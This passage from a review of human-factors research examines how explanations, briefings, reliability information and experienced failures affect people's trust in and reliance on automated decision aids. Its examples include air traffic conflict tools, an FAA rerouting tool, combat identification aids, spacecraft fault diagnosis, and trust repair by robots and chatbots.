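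Oduor's own experiment told people how an aid works without tying that information to a failure. Participants managed a simulated city and tried to maximise the health of its population by adding hospitals, housing and businesses, with suggestions from a decision aid of high or low reliability. Some saw the aid's algorithm as text and some as a diagram. Seeing the algorithm in either format affected reported trust, as did the aid's perceived reliability. This is some evidence that information about how an aid works affects trust even when it doesn't excuse an error, though managing a city is a very different task from spotting a soldier.

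### Errors that look stupid

If people expect automation to be nearly perfect, the most damaging errors should be the ones a person would never make. According to Oduor, Pomranky and colleagues also made this argument. A user who finds a case simple decides quickly and confidently, and assumes the aid will give the same answer. When it doesn't, the error is obvious, and repeated errors of this kind distort the user's view of the aid's value.

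Two target-detection experiments tested the idea by controlling which trials the aid got wrong. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, errors on easy trials led participants to mistrust the aid and to disagree with it more on difficult trials.

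That inference was harmful, at least in the experiment where the aid missed only easy targets. Such an aid complements a person well, because the person can find the easy targets without help and needs the aid for the hard ones. The participants had evidence of when the aid failed, since its misses came on trials they found easy. They could have ignored it on those trials and relied on it for the others. Instead they also distrusted it on the hard trials, where it was most useful. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor specificity.

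One reason may be that people judge difficulty by their own standards. A machine can miss a soldier who is obvious to a person and still detect one who is hidden. But people who fail at an easy task usually do worse at a hard one, so users naturally assume the same of the aid. Telling them that the aid's weaknesses differ from theirs could correct this assumption, and would be a better use of an explanation than asking them to forgive the aid in general.

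#### Trust measured after every trial

Most experiments of this period measured trust with a questionnaire at the end, which can't show how much any one error contributed. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an aid after each of 40 trials. The participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about famous people so that the memory test would not be too easy. On each trial, they saw one of these pictures beside a new one and chose the one they remembered. An aid described as an image recognition algorithm then recommended left or right. The participants gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct.

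The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Yang and colleagues told all participants that it was imperfect but did not give the figure. Because each trial had only two options, participants could always work out from the feedback whether the aid had been right.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
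| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

A failure lowered trust two to four times as much as a success raised it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that failures affected trust and complacency more than successes did when people used an aid to diagnose faults in a supervisory control task. This asymmetry fits the idea that errors stand out because people expect none.

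The rest of the table gives less support to the idea that obvious errors caused most of the loss of trust. If they had, trust should have fallen much further when the person had already chosen the right picture than when the aid's mistake matched their own. The drops were 5.0 and 4.2 points, and the difference fell short of significance (p = .07). The smallest drop, 3.7 points, came when people had the right answer, saw the aid recommend the wrong one and rightly ignored it, even though the aid's error should have been most obvious on those trials. Whether the aid's advice led to a wrong final answer seems to have mattered more, a pattern that Yang and colleagues call outcome bias.

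This test is weaker than the experiments with easy and difficult trials. A first answer can be right by luck in a two-choice task, so some of the "obvious" errors were on trials where the person had guessed. Participants were also warned from the start that the aid was imperfect, which may already have removed the expectation that makes an obvious error shocking.

The figures do show how trust can decline in an aid that is right most of the time. If a failure costs ℓ points and a success earns g, average trust stays level when the aid's reliability is

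r = ℓ / (ℓ + g).

The accuracy at which trust holds steady is 66% with the smallest loss and the largest gain in the table, and 81% with the largest loss and the smallest gain. Trust will tend to fall with use if an aid's accuracy is below this range, and rise if it is above. An aid that is right 75% of the time is within the range, so users could lose trust in it even if they are right only 65% of the time on their own.

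But trust did not collapse in this experiment. After the last trial it averaged 57 points with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Points on a trust scale aren't percentages of correct answers, so it means little that some of these numbers are close to the aid's reliability, but trust rose with reliability and the differences are large. Yang and colleagues' participants saw plenty of errors with no explanation of their cause and still trusted the better aids more, whereas the students at Cameron University had distrusted even reliable aids after seeing errors.

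The general warning may explain part of that difference, and so may the immediate feedback, which let people keep an accurate count. Either would help designers, because a warning and a running score are easier to provide than an explanation of why the aid errs. But Yang and colleagues gave everyone both, so their experiment can't show what either contributed.

They also found no significant sign that a failure by the 90% aid lowered trust more than a failure by the 70% aid. If trust fell because expectations were broken, the 90% aid's failure should have lowered it more, since people have more reason to be surprised when a nearly perfect aid fails. Freel (2025) says it is poorly understood which AI errors do the most damage. Some studies suggest that severe errors are far worse than minor ones, while others suggest that any noticeable error lowers trust by about the same amount.

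#### Machines and human partners

The idea that people hold machines to a higher standard also predicts that they will react more harshly to a machine's error than to a person's. The students in the 2002 experiments behaved that way. Ross (2008), in *Moderators of Trust and Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found the reverse. Participants in a simulated search-and-rescue mission worked with two partners they believed to be either people or robots. After a partner made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they believed it was a person than if they believed it was a robot.

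Perhaps expectations of perfection depend on the task, and people expect machines to excel at some tasks and humans at others. Someone who thinks a human should be able to recognise a terrorist on video will be more surprised when a human fails than when a machine does. This explanation would preserve the general idea that broken expectations reduce trust, but it would mean giving up the claim that people expect near-perfection from automation in general.

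Ross also found that the reliability of one partner affected how reliable people thought the other was and how much they relied on it. If people can't judge two partners independently, they may find it even harder to tell when a single aid works well and when it works poorly.

### Explanations after a robot or chatbot errs

Researchers who study robots and conversational AI use the term trust repair for what a machine does to restore trust after a mistake. It might, for example, apologise, deny the mistake, promise to do better or explain what went wrong. The explanation in these experiments follows a particular error, while the students at Cameron University learned in general terms why their aid might err. Explaining one error can satisfy users without helping them predict when the next is likely.

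Results on trust repair are mixed. Esterwood and Robert at the University of Michigan had a robot violate people's trust and then try to repair it. No strategy fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes (reported by the World Economic Forum, 2023). *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews several such studies and notes that a robot that keeps making mistakes may leave no time for trust to recover between them. A soldier-detecting aid that errs on one slide in ten also gives its users no long stretch without errors.

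Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 experiments in a meta-analysis. In *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, Hindi (2025) summarises it as showing that regaining trust is hard and that apologies don't always help. Esterwood and Robert used only experiments that included a group whose robot made no attempt at repair. This matters because trust can recover unaided. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, two to four correct recommendations would make up for one failure, so an experimenter who compares trust just after an error with trust several trials later may credit an explanation with a recovery that would have happened without it.

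Explanations do not seem to be the best repair in every setting. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated participants' trust and then apologised, denied the violation, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation worked best, and it also made people more willing to collaborate with the robot and less uncomfortable. This is a sensible reaction to a partner whose mistakes have harmed you, but compensation doesn't help you predict the next mistake.

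#### What the explanation says

Kox (2025) found in a simulated military mission that the content of an explanation can affect trust. A partner, either a virtual human or a robot, led the way and warned the participant of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants recovered their belief in the partner's ability after either explanation, but they recovered their belief in its good intentions and integrity only when it said it had failed to detect the threat.

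The explanation "I failed to detect it" gives no cause and no way for the participant to tell which threats the partner will miss next. If trust can fully recover after such a statement, then trust after an explanation is weak evidence of what people have learned from it. Part of the recovery might have happened without any explanation, since the reported comparison is between two explanations. Kox also found no difference between the human and the robotic partner, which is a further reason to doubt that people hold machines to a special standard.

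People's beliefs about the machine may also matter. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), later work by Esterwood and Robert found that explanations are more effective when people think a robot has intentions, and apologies when they think it can feel emotion. Few people would attribute intentions to a program that looks for soldiers in slides, yet an explanation still raised trust in it. Robots that speak in the first person and aids that only display an answer may need to be studied separately.

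#### Trust, preference and use

The experiments also differ in how they define success. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 162 people compared apologies from a chatbot that had shown bias, made something up or got a fact wrong. They generally preferred apologies that included an explanation. For bias they preferred an apology that acknowledged the emotional effect, and for fabrications they had no clear preference. Preferring an apology is different from deciding to rely on the chatbot's next answer, and people can enjoy reading an explanation that isn't useful to them.

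An online experiment with 261 participants, described by TU Dortmund, comes closer to measuring behaviour. A conversational agent failed and then tried to recover, either in a human-like way, with an apology or a follow-up question, or by explaining its output or offering alternatives. Both approaches restored reported trust to about the same degree, but people who received the explanations were more likely to go on using the agent. Trust ratings alone would not have shown this difference, which reflects the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See warned about.

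People can keep using an aid without using it well. The students in the 2003 study also relied more on an aid after an explanation, including when they should not have. To show that the Dortmund explanations improved decisions, an experimenter would have to check whether people kept using the agent for requests it could handle and stopped using it for the rest.

In an experiment reported in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant based on a large language model. Participants trusted the assistant more when it acknowledged its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust, and acknowledging them early tended to work better. The researchers concluded that communicating failures is important for calibrating trust appropriately.

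Higher trust alone cannot support that conclusion, because an assistant that has just given wrong instructions may deserve the lower rating. Early acknowledgement helps regardless of trust, because a builder who hears about a wrong brick straight away has less to take apart. But if the assistant is likely to make a similar mistake later, the builder is better off knowing which steps to check than feeling reassured about all of them.

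## Air traffic and surveillance planners told when a tool is unreliable

Air traffic controllers can use software that warns of conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. If the software expects aircraft to follow their flight plans, it will do worse when they don't. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had controllers use a tool with this kind of weakness in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft deviated from their plans. Before the simulation, one group received a small amount of training that warned them about the free flight scenarios, and another group received none.

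Trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as the training intended, so their trust had some of the specificity that Lee and See ask for. But they performed no better overall than the untrained group. They were more likely to report conflicts, including ones that did not exist, which Masalonis describes as a shift in bias.

Surprisingly, the trained controllers also said that being warned about the tool made them generally more likely to accept its judgments without question. A controller who knows where the tool is weak has less reason to doubt it in other situations. Masalonis considered the extra acceptance mostly appropriate, presumably because the tool was usually right.

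### More conflicts reported, but no better detection

In signal detection terms, controllers can catch more conflicts by changing their bias (c), without any gain in sensitivity (d′). In an invented example, untrained controllers report 70% of real conflicts (the hit rate, H) and 10% of safe pairs (the false alarm rate, F), while trained controllers report 82% and 18%.

| Controllers | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
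|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Trained | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.92 | −0.92 | 1.8 | 0 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, but the trained controllers need less evidence before they report a conflict. The untrained controllers lean towards staying silent, a bias the trained controllers don't show in either direction.

This could still make the airspace safer. If 100 pairs of aircraft in every 1,000 are in conflict, the trained controllers catch 82 of them instead of 70, but they report 162 false conflicts instead of 90. The share of pairs they judge correctly falls from 88% to 82%. They make six extra false reports for each extra conflict they catch, which is worthwhile if missing a conflict is more than six times as bad as reporting a false one. In air traffic control it almost certainly is, although a controller who keeps moving aircraft to avoid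 false conflicts will have less time for the rest of the job.

The training was about free flight, so a controller who used it well would check more carefully there and work as before in normal traffic. If the checking worked, sensitivity in free flight would rise. A greater readiness to report conflicts, however, could come from any reminder that the tool makes mistakes. Bagheri and Jamieson's briefing has the same problem.

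#### Doubting the tool's silence or accepting its alerts

Two different habits could have produced this shift. The trained controllers may have become suspicious when the tool was silent and reported conflicts it had not flagged, or they may have passed on more of its alerts, both true and false. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that researchers treat people's responses to alerts and to silence as separate behaviours, because an aid's false alarms and misses can affect them differently.

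Controllers' lower trust in free flight fits the first habit, and their greater acceptance of the tool's judgments fits the second. An experimenter would have to sort the extra false reports by whether the tool was alerting or silent, and by whether the scenario was free flight, to separate the two. Extra false reports in free flight while the tool was silent would be evidence that controllers had applied what they learned, whereas if they had accepted extra false alerts, that would suggest they over-relied on the tool in the condition they had been told about.

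Masalonis also found that untrained controllers who trusted the tool more accepted its judgments more readily, but found no such relationship among trained controllers. Perhaps the training gave them a better basis for their decisions than a general feeling about the tool. That would be valuable, because trust formed on the job can be badly wrong. But the finding is weak evidence for this explanation. If nearly all the trained controllers accepted the tool's judgments readily, there would be little variation for trust to predict. A relationship can also be about equally strong in two groups but statistically significant in only one.

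Other kinds of information about reliability have also changed bias without improving sensitivity. Schuler describes a 2017 experiment in which Fletcher and colleagues gave people a visual alarm that indicated likelihood, to help them pick out possible enemy submarines in a radar simulation. The alarm affected their bias and where they focused their attention, but it did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

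### The FAA experiment: three slides and a reference card

Masalonis returned to the question in the 2017 study for the Federal Aviation Administration. Woroch and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers, aged 25 to 52, from the agency's technical centre. None had experience with tools for traffic flow management, which involves routing streams of aircraft around bad weather and congestion. The experimenters gave eight volunteers extra training about the tool and matched them with the other eight on age, gender and experience of human factors research.

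In each of ten scenarios, participants had four minutes to reroute five flights whose planned route was closed by severe weather. Each flight had six other routes to choose from, and participants tried to pick the one with the highest score:

score = 8.1(70 − weather) + 14(20 − own congestion) + 9(20 − neighbour's congestion) + 7.4(20 − delay).

Congestion is the number of aircraft forecast along the route in the participant's own airspace or the neighbouring centre's, and delay is in minutes. Weather matters most despite its modest multiplier, because it ranged from 1 to 50 on the open routes and could lower a route's score by almost 400 points. Congestion in the participant's own airspace ranged from 1 to 15 and could lower the score by at most 196.

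To see these values, participants had to click on each route and wait three seconds. In eight of the ten scenarios, a recommendation tool marked either one or three routes for each flight and filled in their details. When it marked one, a participant who wanted to check the other five for every flight would spend 75 of the 240 seconds waiting. Participants who finished late lost at least 500 points.

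Meanwhile, participants had to report any sector that turned red on a grid of the national airspace and deal with messages in a log. A low-workload scenario had eight of these interruptions, or one every 30 seconds on average. A high-workload scenario had 20, or one every 12 seconds.

#### When the tool was reliable

The tool used one of two algorithms, and each was reliable for one direction of traffic.

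| | Eastbound flights | Westbound flights |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Algorithm Y | Unreliable | Reliable |

In a reliable scenario with one recommendation per flight, the tool picked the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. In an unreliable scenario, it picked the second-best route for two flights and the third-best for three. These single recommendations were mediocre at worst, since none was among the three lowest-scoring routes.

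Everyone learned that the quality of the recommendations would vary from scenario to scenario. The trained group saw three more slides, which explained when the quality would be high or low, and kept a printed summary as a reference card. The slides attributed the difference to Algorithm X having been developed with dispatchers from United Airlines and staff at the centres handling its eastbound flights, and Algorithm Y with their counterparts for JetBlue's westbound flights. This explanation was made up, since the experimenters chose which routes the tool would recommend, but it made the pattern easier to remember.

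Both groups saw the algorithm and the direction of traffic before each scenario, but only the trained group knew what the combination meant. Neither the algorithm nor the direction was useful alone. Woroch and colleagues also used a differently named algorithm in the untrained group's practice scenarios to make the pattern harder to work out.

This design solves one problem with the engine-monitoring experiment. Both groups had heard that the tool was imperfect, so a difference between them can't come from that warning alone. The screen also showed participants which condition they were in, so they never had to judge this themselves, as a parcel inspector or a controller would.

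#### A benefit only when people were busy

| Scenarios | Trained group compared with untrained | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | No difference in score | F(1,14) = 0.01, p = 0.942 |
| Recommendations, low workload | No difference in score | t(14) = 0.39, p = 0.703 |
| Recommendations, high workload | Higher score | t(14) = 2.99, p = 0.010 |
| All with recommendations | Higher score, not significant | F(1,14) = 3.35, p = 0.089 |

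Trained participants did better when they were busy, and the effect of training depended significantly on workload (F(1,14) = 13.29, p = 0.003). With time to spare, participants could look up the alternatives and recover from a poor recommendation whether or not they had expected one. Both groups completed the other tasks with over 90% accuracy and the trained group was no slower overall, so its gain did not come from neglecting those tasks.

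The t value for high workload implies a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect to get from three slides and a card. Estimates from groups of eight are imprecise, and those that reach statistical significance tend to be too high.

Trained participants' reported reliance on the tool followed its actual reliability much more closely than untrained participants' did. After each flight, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they had relied on the recommendation. The average across both groups was 6.48 in reliable scenarios and 4.11 in unreliable ones, but nearly all of the difference came from the trained participants. The untrained participants said they relied on the tool about equally in both (interaction F(1,14) = 20.79, p < 0.001). Ratings of the tool's performance had a similar pattern. Trained participants gave it 7.19 in reliable scenarios and 4.03 in unreliable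 ones, while untrained participants gave it 5.46 and 4.75.

These ratings are good evidence that people understood the slides but weaker evidence about behaviour, since a participant who knows that the tool is supposed to be unreliable in a scenario may report relying on it less without choosing differently. Participants also rated the tool's performance before they saw the scores of all the routes, so the trained group could have based their ratings on the reference card.

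At the end of the session, the trained group rated the tool's overall performance higher (7.13 against 5.00, p = 0.010) and said they were more likely to use its suggestions (6.56 against 4.81, p = 0.043). They also trusted it more (6.25 against 4.88), but that difference was not significant. Both groups had used the same tool, with the same number of poor recommendations. As in the 2003 experiment, hearing where the tool was weak seems to have made people more willing to use it.

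### Did the training save time?

Woroch and colleagues attribute the benefit to saved effort. Trained participants knew when they could rely on the tool, so they did not need to evaluate all the options as thoroughly. This helped when other tasks left little time for evaluation, but made no difference when participants had enough time to check everything.

The task's waiting times and success rates make this plausible. Someone who accepted the tool's single recommendation in a reliable scenario could avoid up to 75 seconds of waiting and still get the best route for four flights in five. In an unreliable scenario, the same person would know to use that time to look for a better route.

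The most direct test of whether people used the information selectively would be to count the routes they looked up. If they did, trained participants would have looked up fewer routes than untrained ones in reliable scenarios and more in unreliable ones. Woroch and colleagues analysed scores, response times and ratings, but not these counts. The effect of training on scores did not depend significantly on the tool's reliability. Their results therefore provide no evidence of selective use, but they don't refute it, because saving time in reliable scenarios and searching harder in unreliable ones could each raise scores by a similar amount.

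Trained participants rated the physical demand of the task at 2.77 out of 10, against 5.61 for the untrained group (p = 0.005). The questionnaire gave communications and key presses as examples of physical demand. Reading the three training slides may have led people to click less, since it is hard to see how else it would make a computer task less physical. But the two groups may also have interpreted the question differently, and Woroch and colleagues found no comparable difference in ratings of mental demand or effort.

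Participants relying more on the tool in every scenario could explain the scores equally well. The third-best of six routes is a decent choice for someone with no time to look further, so participants might have gained from accepting more recommendations even when the tool was unreliable. The slides could have encouraged this by making the tool seem well designed. A third group, told how carefully airlines and controllers had helped develop the algorithms but not when each one worked, would show how much of the gain came from knowing the conditions.

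Some independent evidence suggests that information about reliability helps most when people are busy. In a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, which Schuler describes, people steered with a joystick while monitoring numbers for a signal. Some had an alarm that was simply on or off, and others had one with four levels of likelihood. The graded alarm helped only when the steering was difficult. This study was also small, with only six participants, though it ran to about 8,000 trials.

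#### A second untrained group

The most serious problem with the 2017 result comes from its follow-up. In *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* (2019), Woroch and Zingale gave eight new novices the same rerouting task to test whether hands-on training was better than watching slides. The new participants learned the task from screenshots, while the earlier ones had practised with the software between slides. Nobody told the new group when the tool would be reliable. Woroch and Zingale compared this group with the eight untrained participants from 2017.

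They expected the new group to do worse. It did on the first practice scenario, but caught up by the second, and it outperformed the 2017 group in the high-workload scenarios of the main experiment. The effect of group depended on workload (F(1,14) = 10.7, p = 0.006), as it had in the comparison between the 2017 untrained and trained groups.

Under high workload, two groups outscored the eight people in the 2017 untrained group, and only one of the two knew when the tool was reliable. Woroch and Zingale suggest that the new participants may have been better at the task. It seems at least as likely that the 2017 untrained group was unusually bad at working under pressure. If so, the trained group's score may have been typical for novices, and the three slides may have done little or nothing for performance.

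The scenarios without recommendations were meant to guard against this. The groups scored alike in them, which Woroch and colleagues took as a sign that they were equally able. But each participant completed only one such scenario at high workload, which is too few to detect a modest difference in how people cope with pressure. Comparing the trained group from 2017 directly with the new group from 2019 would be more informative, since both faced the same scenarios but only one knew the conditions. Even so, each group had only eight people, and the two had learned the task in different ways.

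Woroch and Zingale also report that their two groups had similar scores on a questionnaire about the tendency to over-rely on automation. The averages, standard deviations and test result are identical to those the 2017 report gives for a different pair of groups, so they were probably copied by mistake. We therefore don't know how well the groups matched on this tendency.

The follow-up casts less doubt on the findings about reliance. In 2017 the trained participants' ratings differed sharply between reliable and unreliable scenarios, and a generally weak comparison group would not produce that difference. But the contrast with untrained people may be smaller than it looked, because participants in the 2019 analysis also reported relying more on the tool when it was reliable, although none of them had been told about the conditions. They could see the details of the recommended routes and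 presumably noticed when these were poor.

#### Novices and traffic managers

At least six of the 16 participants in the 2017 study worked in the agency's human factors laboratory, where they may have thought more about unreliable automation than most people. None worked as traffic managers. Woroch and colleagues note that experienced traffic managers have their own solutions that have worked before, and may ignore a tool that disagrees with them even when they are very busy. It may be useful to tell these managers where the tool does better or works faster than they do, whereas novices are still learning what makes a route good.

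A designer who knows when a tool is likely to fail could also adjust how many recommendations it gives. When the tool was reliable, participants scored higher with one recommendation per flight than with three (p = 0.039), which supports giving only one. Woroch and colleagues conclude that an unreliable tool should give several, but in the unreliable scenarios the difference between one and three was not significant (p = 0.264), so they have little evidence for this.

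### Surveillance planners who could see the context

People who brief operators have to anticipate the conditions in which a tool will fail, and operators have to remember them. Another approach is to display the relevant facts next to each recommendation. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tried this in a simulation of military surveillance planning. The 17 participants had to reassign surveillance assets at short notice and replan their routes, under low or high task demand. They worked without a decision aid, with one that recommended a decision, or with one that also displayed contextual information.

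Rovira and colleagues use "contextual information" to mean the current state of the factors that affect how reliable the recommendation is. For example, a tool might recommend sending an aircraft to photograph a bridge on the assumption that skies are clear. A planner who can see that the weather report is six hours old has a reason to doubt the recommendation. The planner has to draw this conclusion from the display, whereas the FAA slides explicitly identified the unreliable combinations.

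The tool's advice was right 80% of the time. When it was right, participants got significantly better surveillance coverage than they did manually. When it was wrong, their performance suffered, but the contextual information made the loss smaller. This is closer to what a disclosure should do than the air traffic controllers' shift in bias, because the information helped when the advice was wrong.

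Whether such a display is worthwhile overall depends on what it costs when the advice is good. With a tool of reliability r, a display that recovers G points of coverage on each failure and loses K points on each success changes average coverage by

(1 − r)G − rK.

At 80% reliability, the display lowers average coverage if K is more than a quarter of G. Recovering ten points on every failure would raise average coverage by two points, but losing 2.5 points on every success would cancel that gain. Such a loss could occur if planners spent time studying the context of good recommendations or began to reject them. Average coverage is not the only consideration, because a planner who misses one important target may care far more about the rare bad recommendation than about a small loss on all the others.

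The method also requires operators to know which facts matter. An experienced planner understands why an old weather report makes a recommendation doubtful, but a novice may need to be told. A display and a briefing could therefore work better together than either alone. The people monitoring engines and the air traffic controllers had only the briefing. The FAA participants had a little of both, since the screen named the algorithm and the card explained its significance.

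### Soldiers told how far to believe an identification aid

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told people how often one particular answer from an aid was correct. According to Schuler, their participants judged whether targets were friends or enemies, either unaided or with a combat identification aid that was 67% or 80% reliable. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. Some participants learned the aid's positive predictive value, which is the probability that a target is what an alert indicates. The more often an "unknown" turns out to be an enemy, the less further evidence a soldier should need before treating the target as hostile. Participants who knew the figure adjusted this threshold to suit it, and so relied on the aid more appropriately than those who did not know it. A shift in bias was the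 right response here because the soldier cannot see why a given target is unknown and can only decide how much weight to give the label. This figure helped, unlike the overall figure that led some of Wiegmann's participants into probability matching, perhaps because it applied to a single answer.

The way an aid presents its reliability can affect more than the threshold. In *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009), Bryant summarises a Canadian defence research project that included three experiments on trust in these aids. In the last experiment, participants' sensitivity, or ability to tell targets apart, increased when the display conveyed reliability through a graphic that became degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the main display instead of separate from it. Both this experiment and the surveillance experiment changed what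 people saw while deciding, and in both the benefit went beyond a general readiness to say yes or no.

Hollands later worked on automated targeting aids that were biased towards one kind of answer. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, he explains that people who knew about an aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. The aid greatly improved detection, whichever way it was biased. Motherboard concluded that the aid helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it, but the claim about knowing how far to trust it doesn't follow from what Hollands said. If users know that an aid is too ready to label people as soldiers, they should demand more evidence before agreeing with it, but these participants moved towards the aid's bias. They may have assumed that the designers had a good reason for the bias, such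 as enemies being common in the area. Their response would be sensible if there were such a reason, but otherwise telling them about the bias could make them more likely to shoot a civilian.

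## Operators who experience failures compared with operators who are only told

Operators of an aid that rarely fails get little practice at noticing failures. Many miss the first failure and do much better at the second, a pattern researchers call the first-failure effect. If a briefing can prepare operators for that first failure, trainers don't need to make the aid fail in front of them.

Bowden, Griffiths, Strickland and Loft (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested this in simulated air traffic control. Some participants worked unaided. The others had automation that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one conflict in the session. Before that failure, their expectations of its reliability came only from the instructions. The instructions led some participants to expect constant reliability and others to expect it to vary, and the failure came when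 participants expected reliability to be either high or low.

Participants were better at catching the conflict the automation missed if it came when they expected reliability to be low. The automation had worked perfectly for everyone until then, so experience of failures can't explain the difference. Participants also trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, but their trust grew as they worked with it. The automation reduced their workload, yet they did no better on the tasks it left to them and felt less engaged.

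So an expectation alone can help people catch a first failure. But people who expect low reliability throughout may just be suspicious throughout, which is also the problem with Bagheri and Jamieson's briefing. The results for people who expected reliability to vary are more informative, because they could benefit only by being more careful at some times than at others.

A second source of information can also reveal a failure, if it doesn't fail too. A follow-up, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), concluded that adding simpler automation to a more advanced system could help when only the advanced system fails, but could do harm when both fail. Operators may well take the lack of a warning from the simpler system as confirmation that nothing is wrong.

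### Told about misses, or shown them

Researchers in Berlin compared operators who were only warned that an aid could fail with operators who were warned and also experienced failures. They used a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system runs by itself until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check its diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They also have to log a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

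For the 2008 experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to identify and manage faults by hand, so they had the skills to check the aid, AFIRA. On another day, the experimenters told all of them that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then trained with a version that missed two of ten faults, and the other half with one that missed none. The experimenter gave feedback on how many faults the students had detected so that nobody in the first group would overlook the misses.

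In the 100-minute test, AFIRA handled the first nine of 14 faults correctly. It missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned and shown misses | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on system information per minute, with no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

The 80% is striking because these people had been told a few hours earlier that this could happen. The percentages work out to two of 11 people and eight of ten, although the group that was only warned should have had 12 members. Even if the two missing people had both caught the fault, eight of 12 would have overlooked it.

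The two groups did almost equally well on the second fault that the aid missed. That fault was probably no easier to spot than the first, since the operators who had already experienced failures did equally well on both. Most of the others seem to have learned from one real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. But everyone heard the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, and without it perhaps everyone would have overlooked the first fault.

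The students who had seen misses in training checked the system about a third more often while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between the people who caught the first missed fault and those who did not, so the extra checking may not explain the trained students' success. The training may instead have helped by giving students practice at recognising a fault that arrives without an alarm, which a warning to check the system does not provide.

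#### A wrong diagnosis at the end

The students' experience of missed faults did not help them when AFIRA named the wrong fault. Both groups had checked about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting its earlier diagnoses. When the diagnosis was wrong, 74% of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Participants who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

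An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) found the opposite pattern. The aid's failures during training were wrong diagnoses. Students who experienced them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but did not look at the system any more often while the aid was silent.

Bahner and colleagues regard this separation, which Lee and See call functional specificity, as desirable. An operator who stops believing an aid's diagnoses because it missed an alarm may lose useful advice. But apart from a run of correct diagnoses, these students had little evidence that the diagnoses deserved trust, and the warning had covered the whole aid.

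Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also published a fuller study of wrong diagnoses in 2008, with 24 participants. They measured how much of the necessary information participants looked at to verify a diagnosis before acting on it. Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more of this information, but still not all of it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants in that study, about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis. With so few errors, it is hard to tell whether the training prevented any.

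The rates of 21% and 74% come from the same laboratory and very similar tasks. Experience of wrong diagnoses in training can't explain the whole gap, because in later work only about a fifth of people without that experience followed a wrong diagnosis. The share of people an aid misleads evidently depends on details of the task, so comparisons within an experiment are much safer than comparisons between experiments.

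### How long one failure lasts

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested 88 engineering students, a large enough sample to compare errors as well as checking. All the students were told that AFIRA was highly reliable but imperfect, and Reichenbach and colleagues add that the experimenters also warned them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. AFIRA then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

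| Followed the last, wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct | After 20 correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only warned | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Warned, and had met a wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The early failure cut errors by about three quarters (p < .03). This is the best evidence in these experiments that experience adds something to a warning, though it rests on 11 errors. The difference would not have been significant with one fewer error in the top row and one more in the bottom row.

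The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one had no significant effect. Among people who had only been warned, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, which is the opposite of what we would expect if good performance gradually made them complacent.

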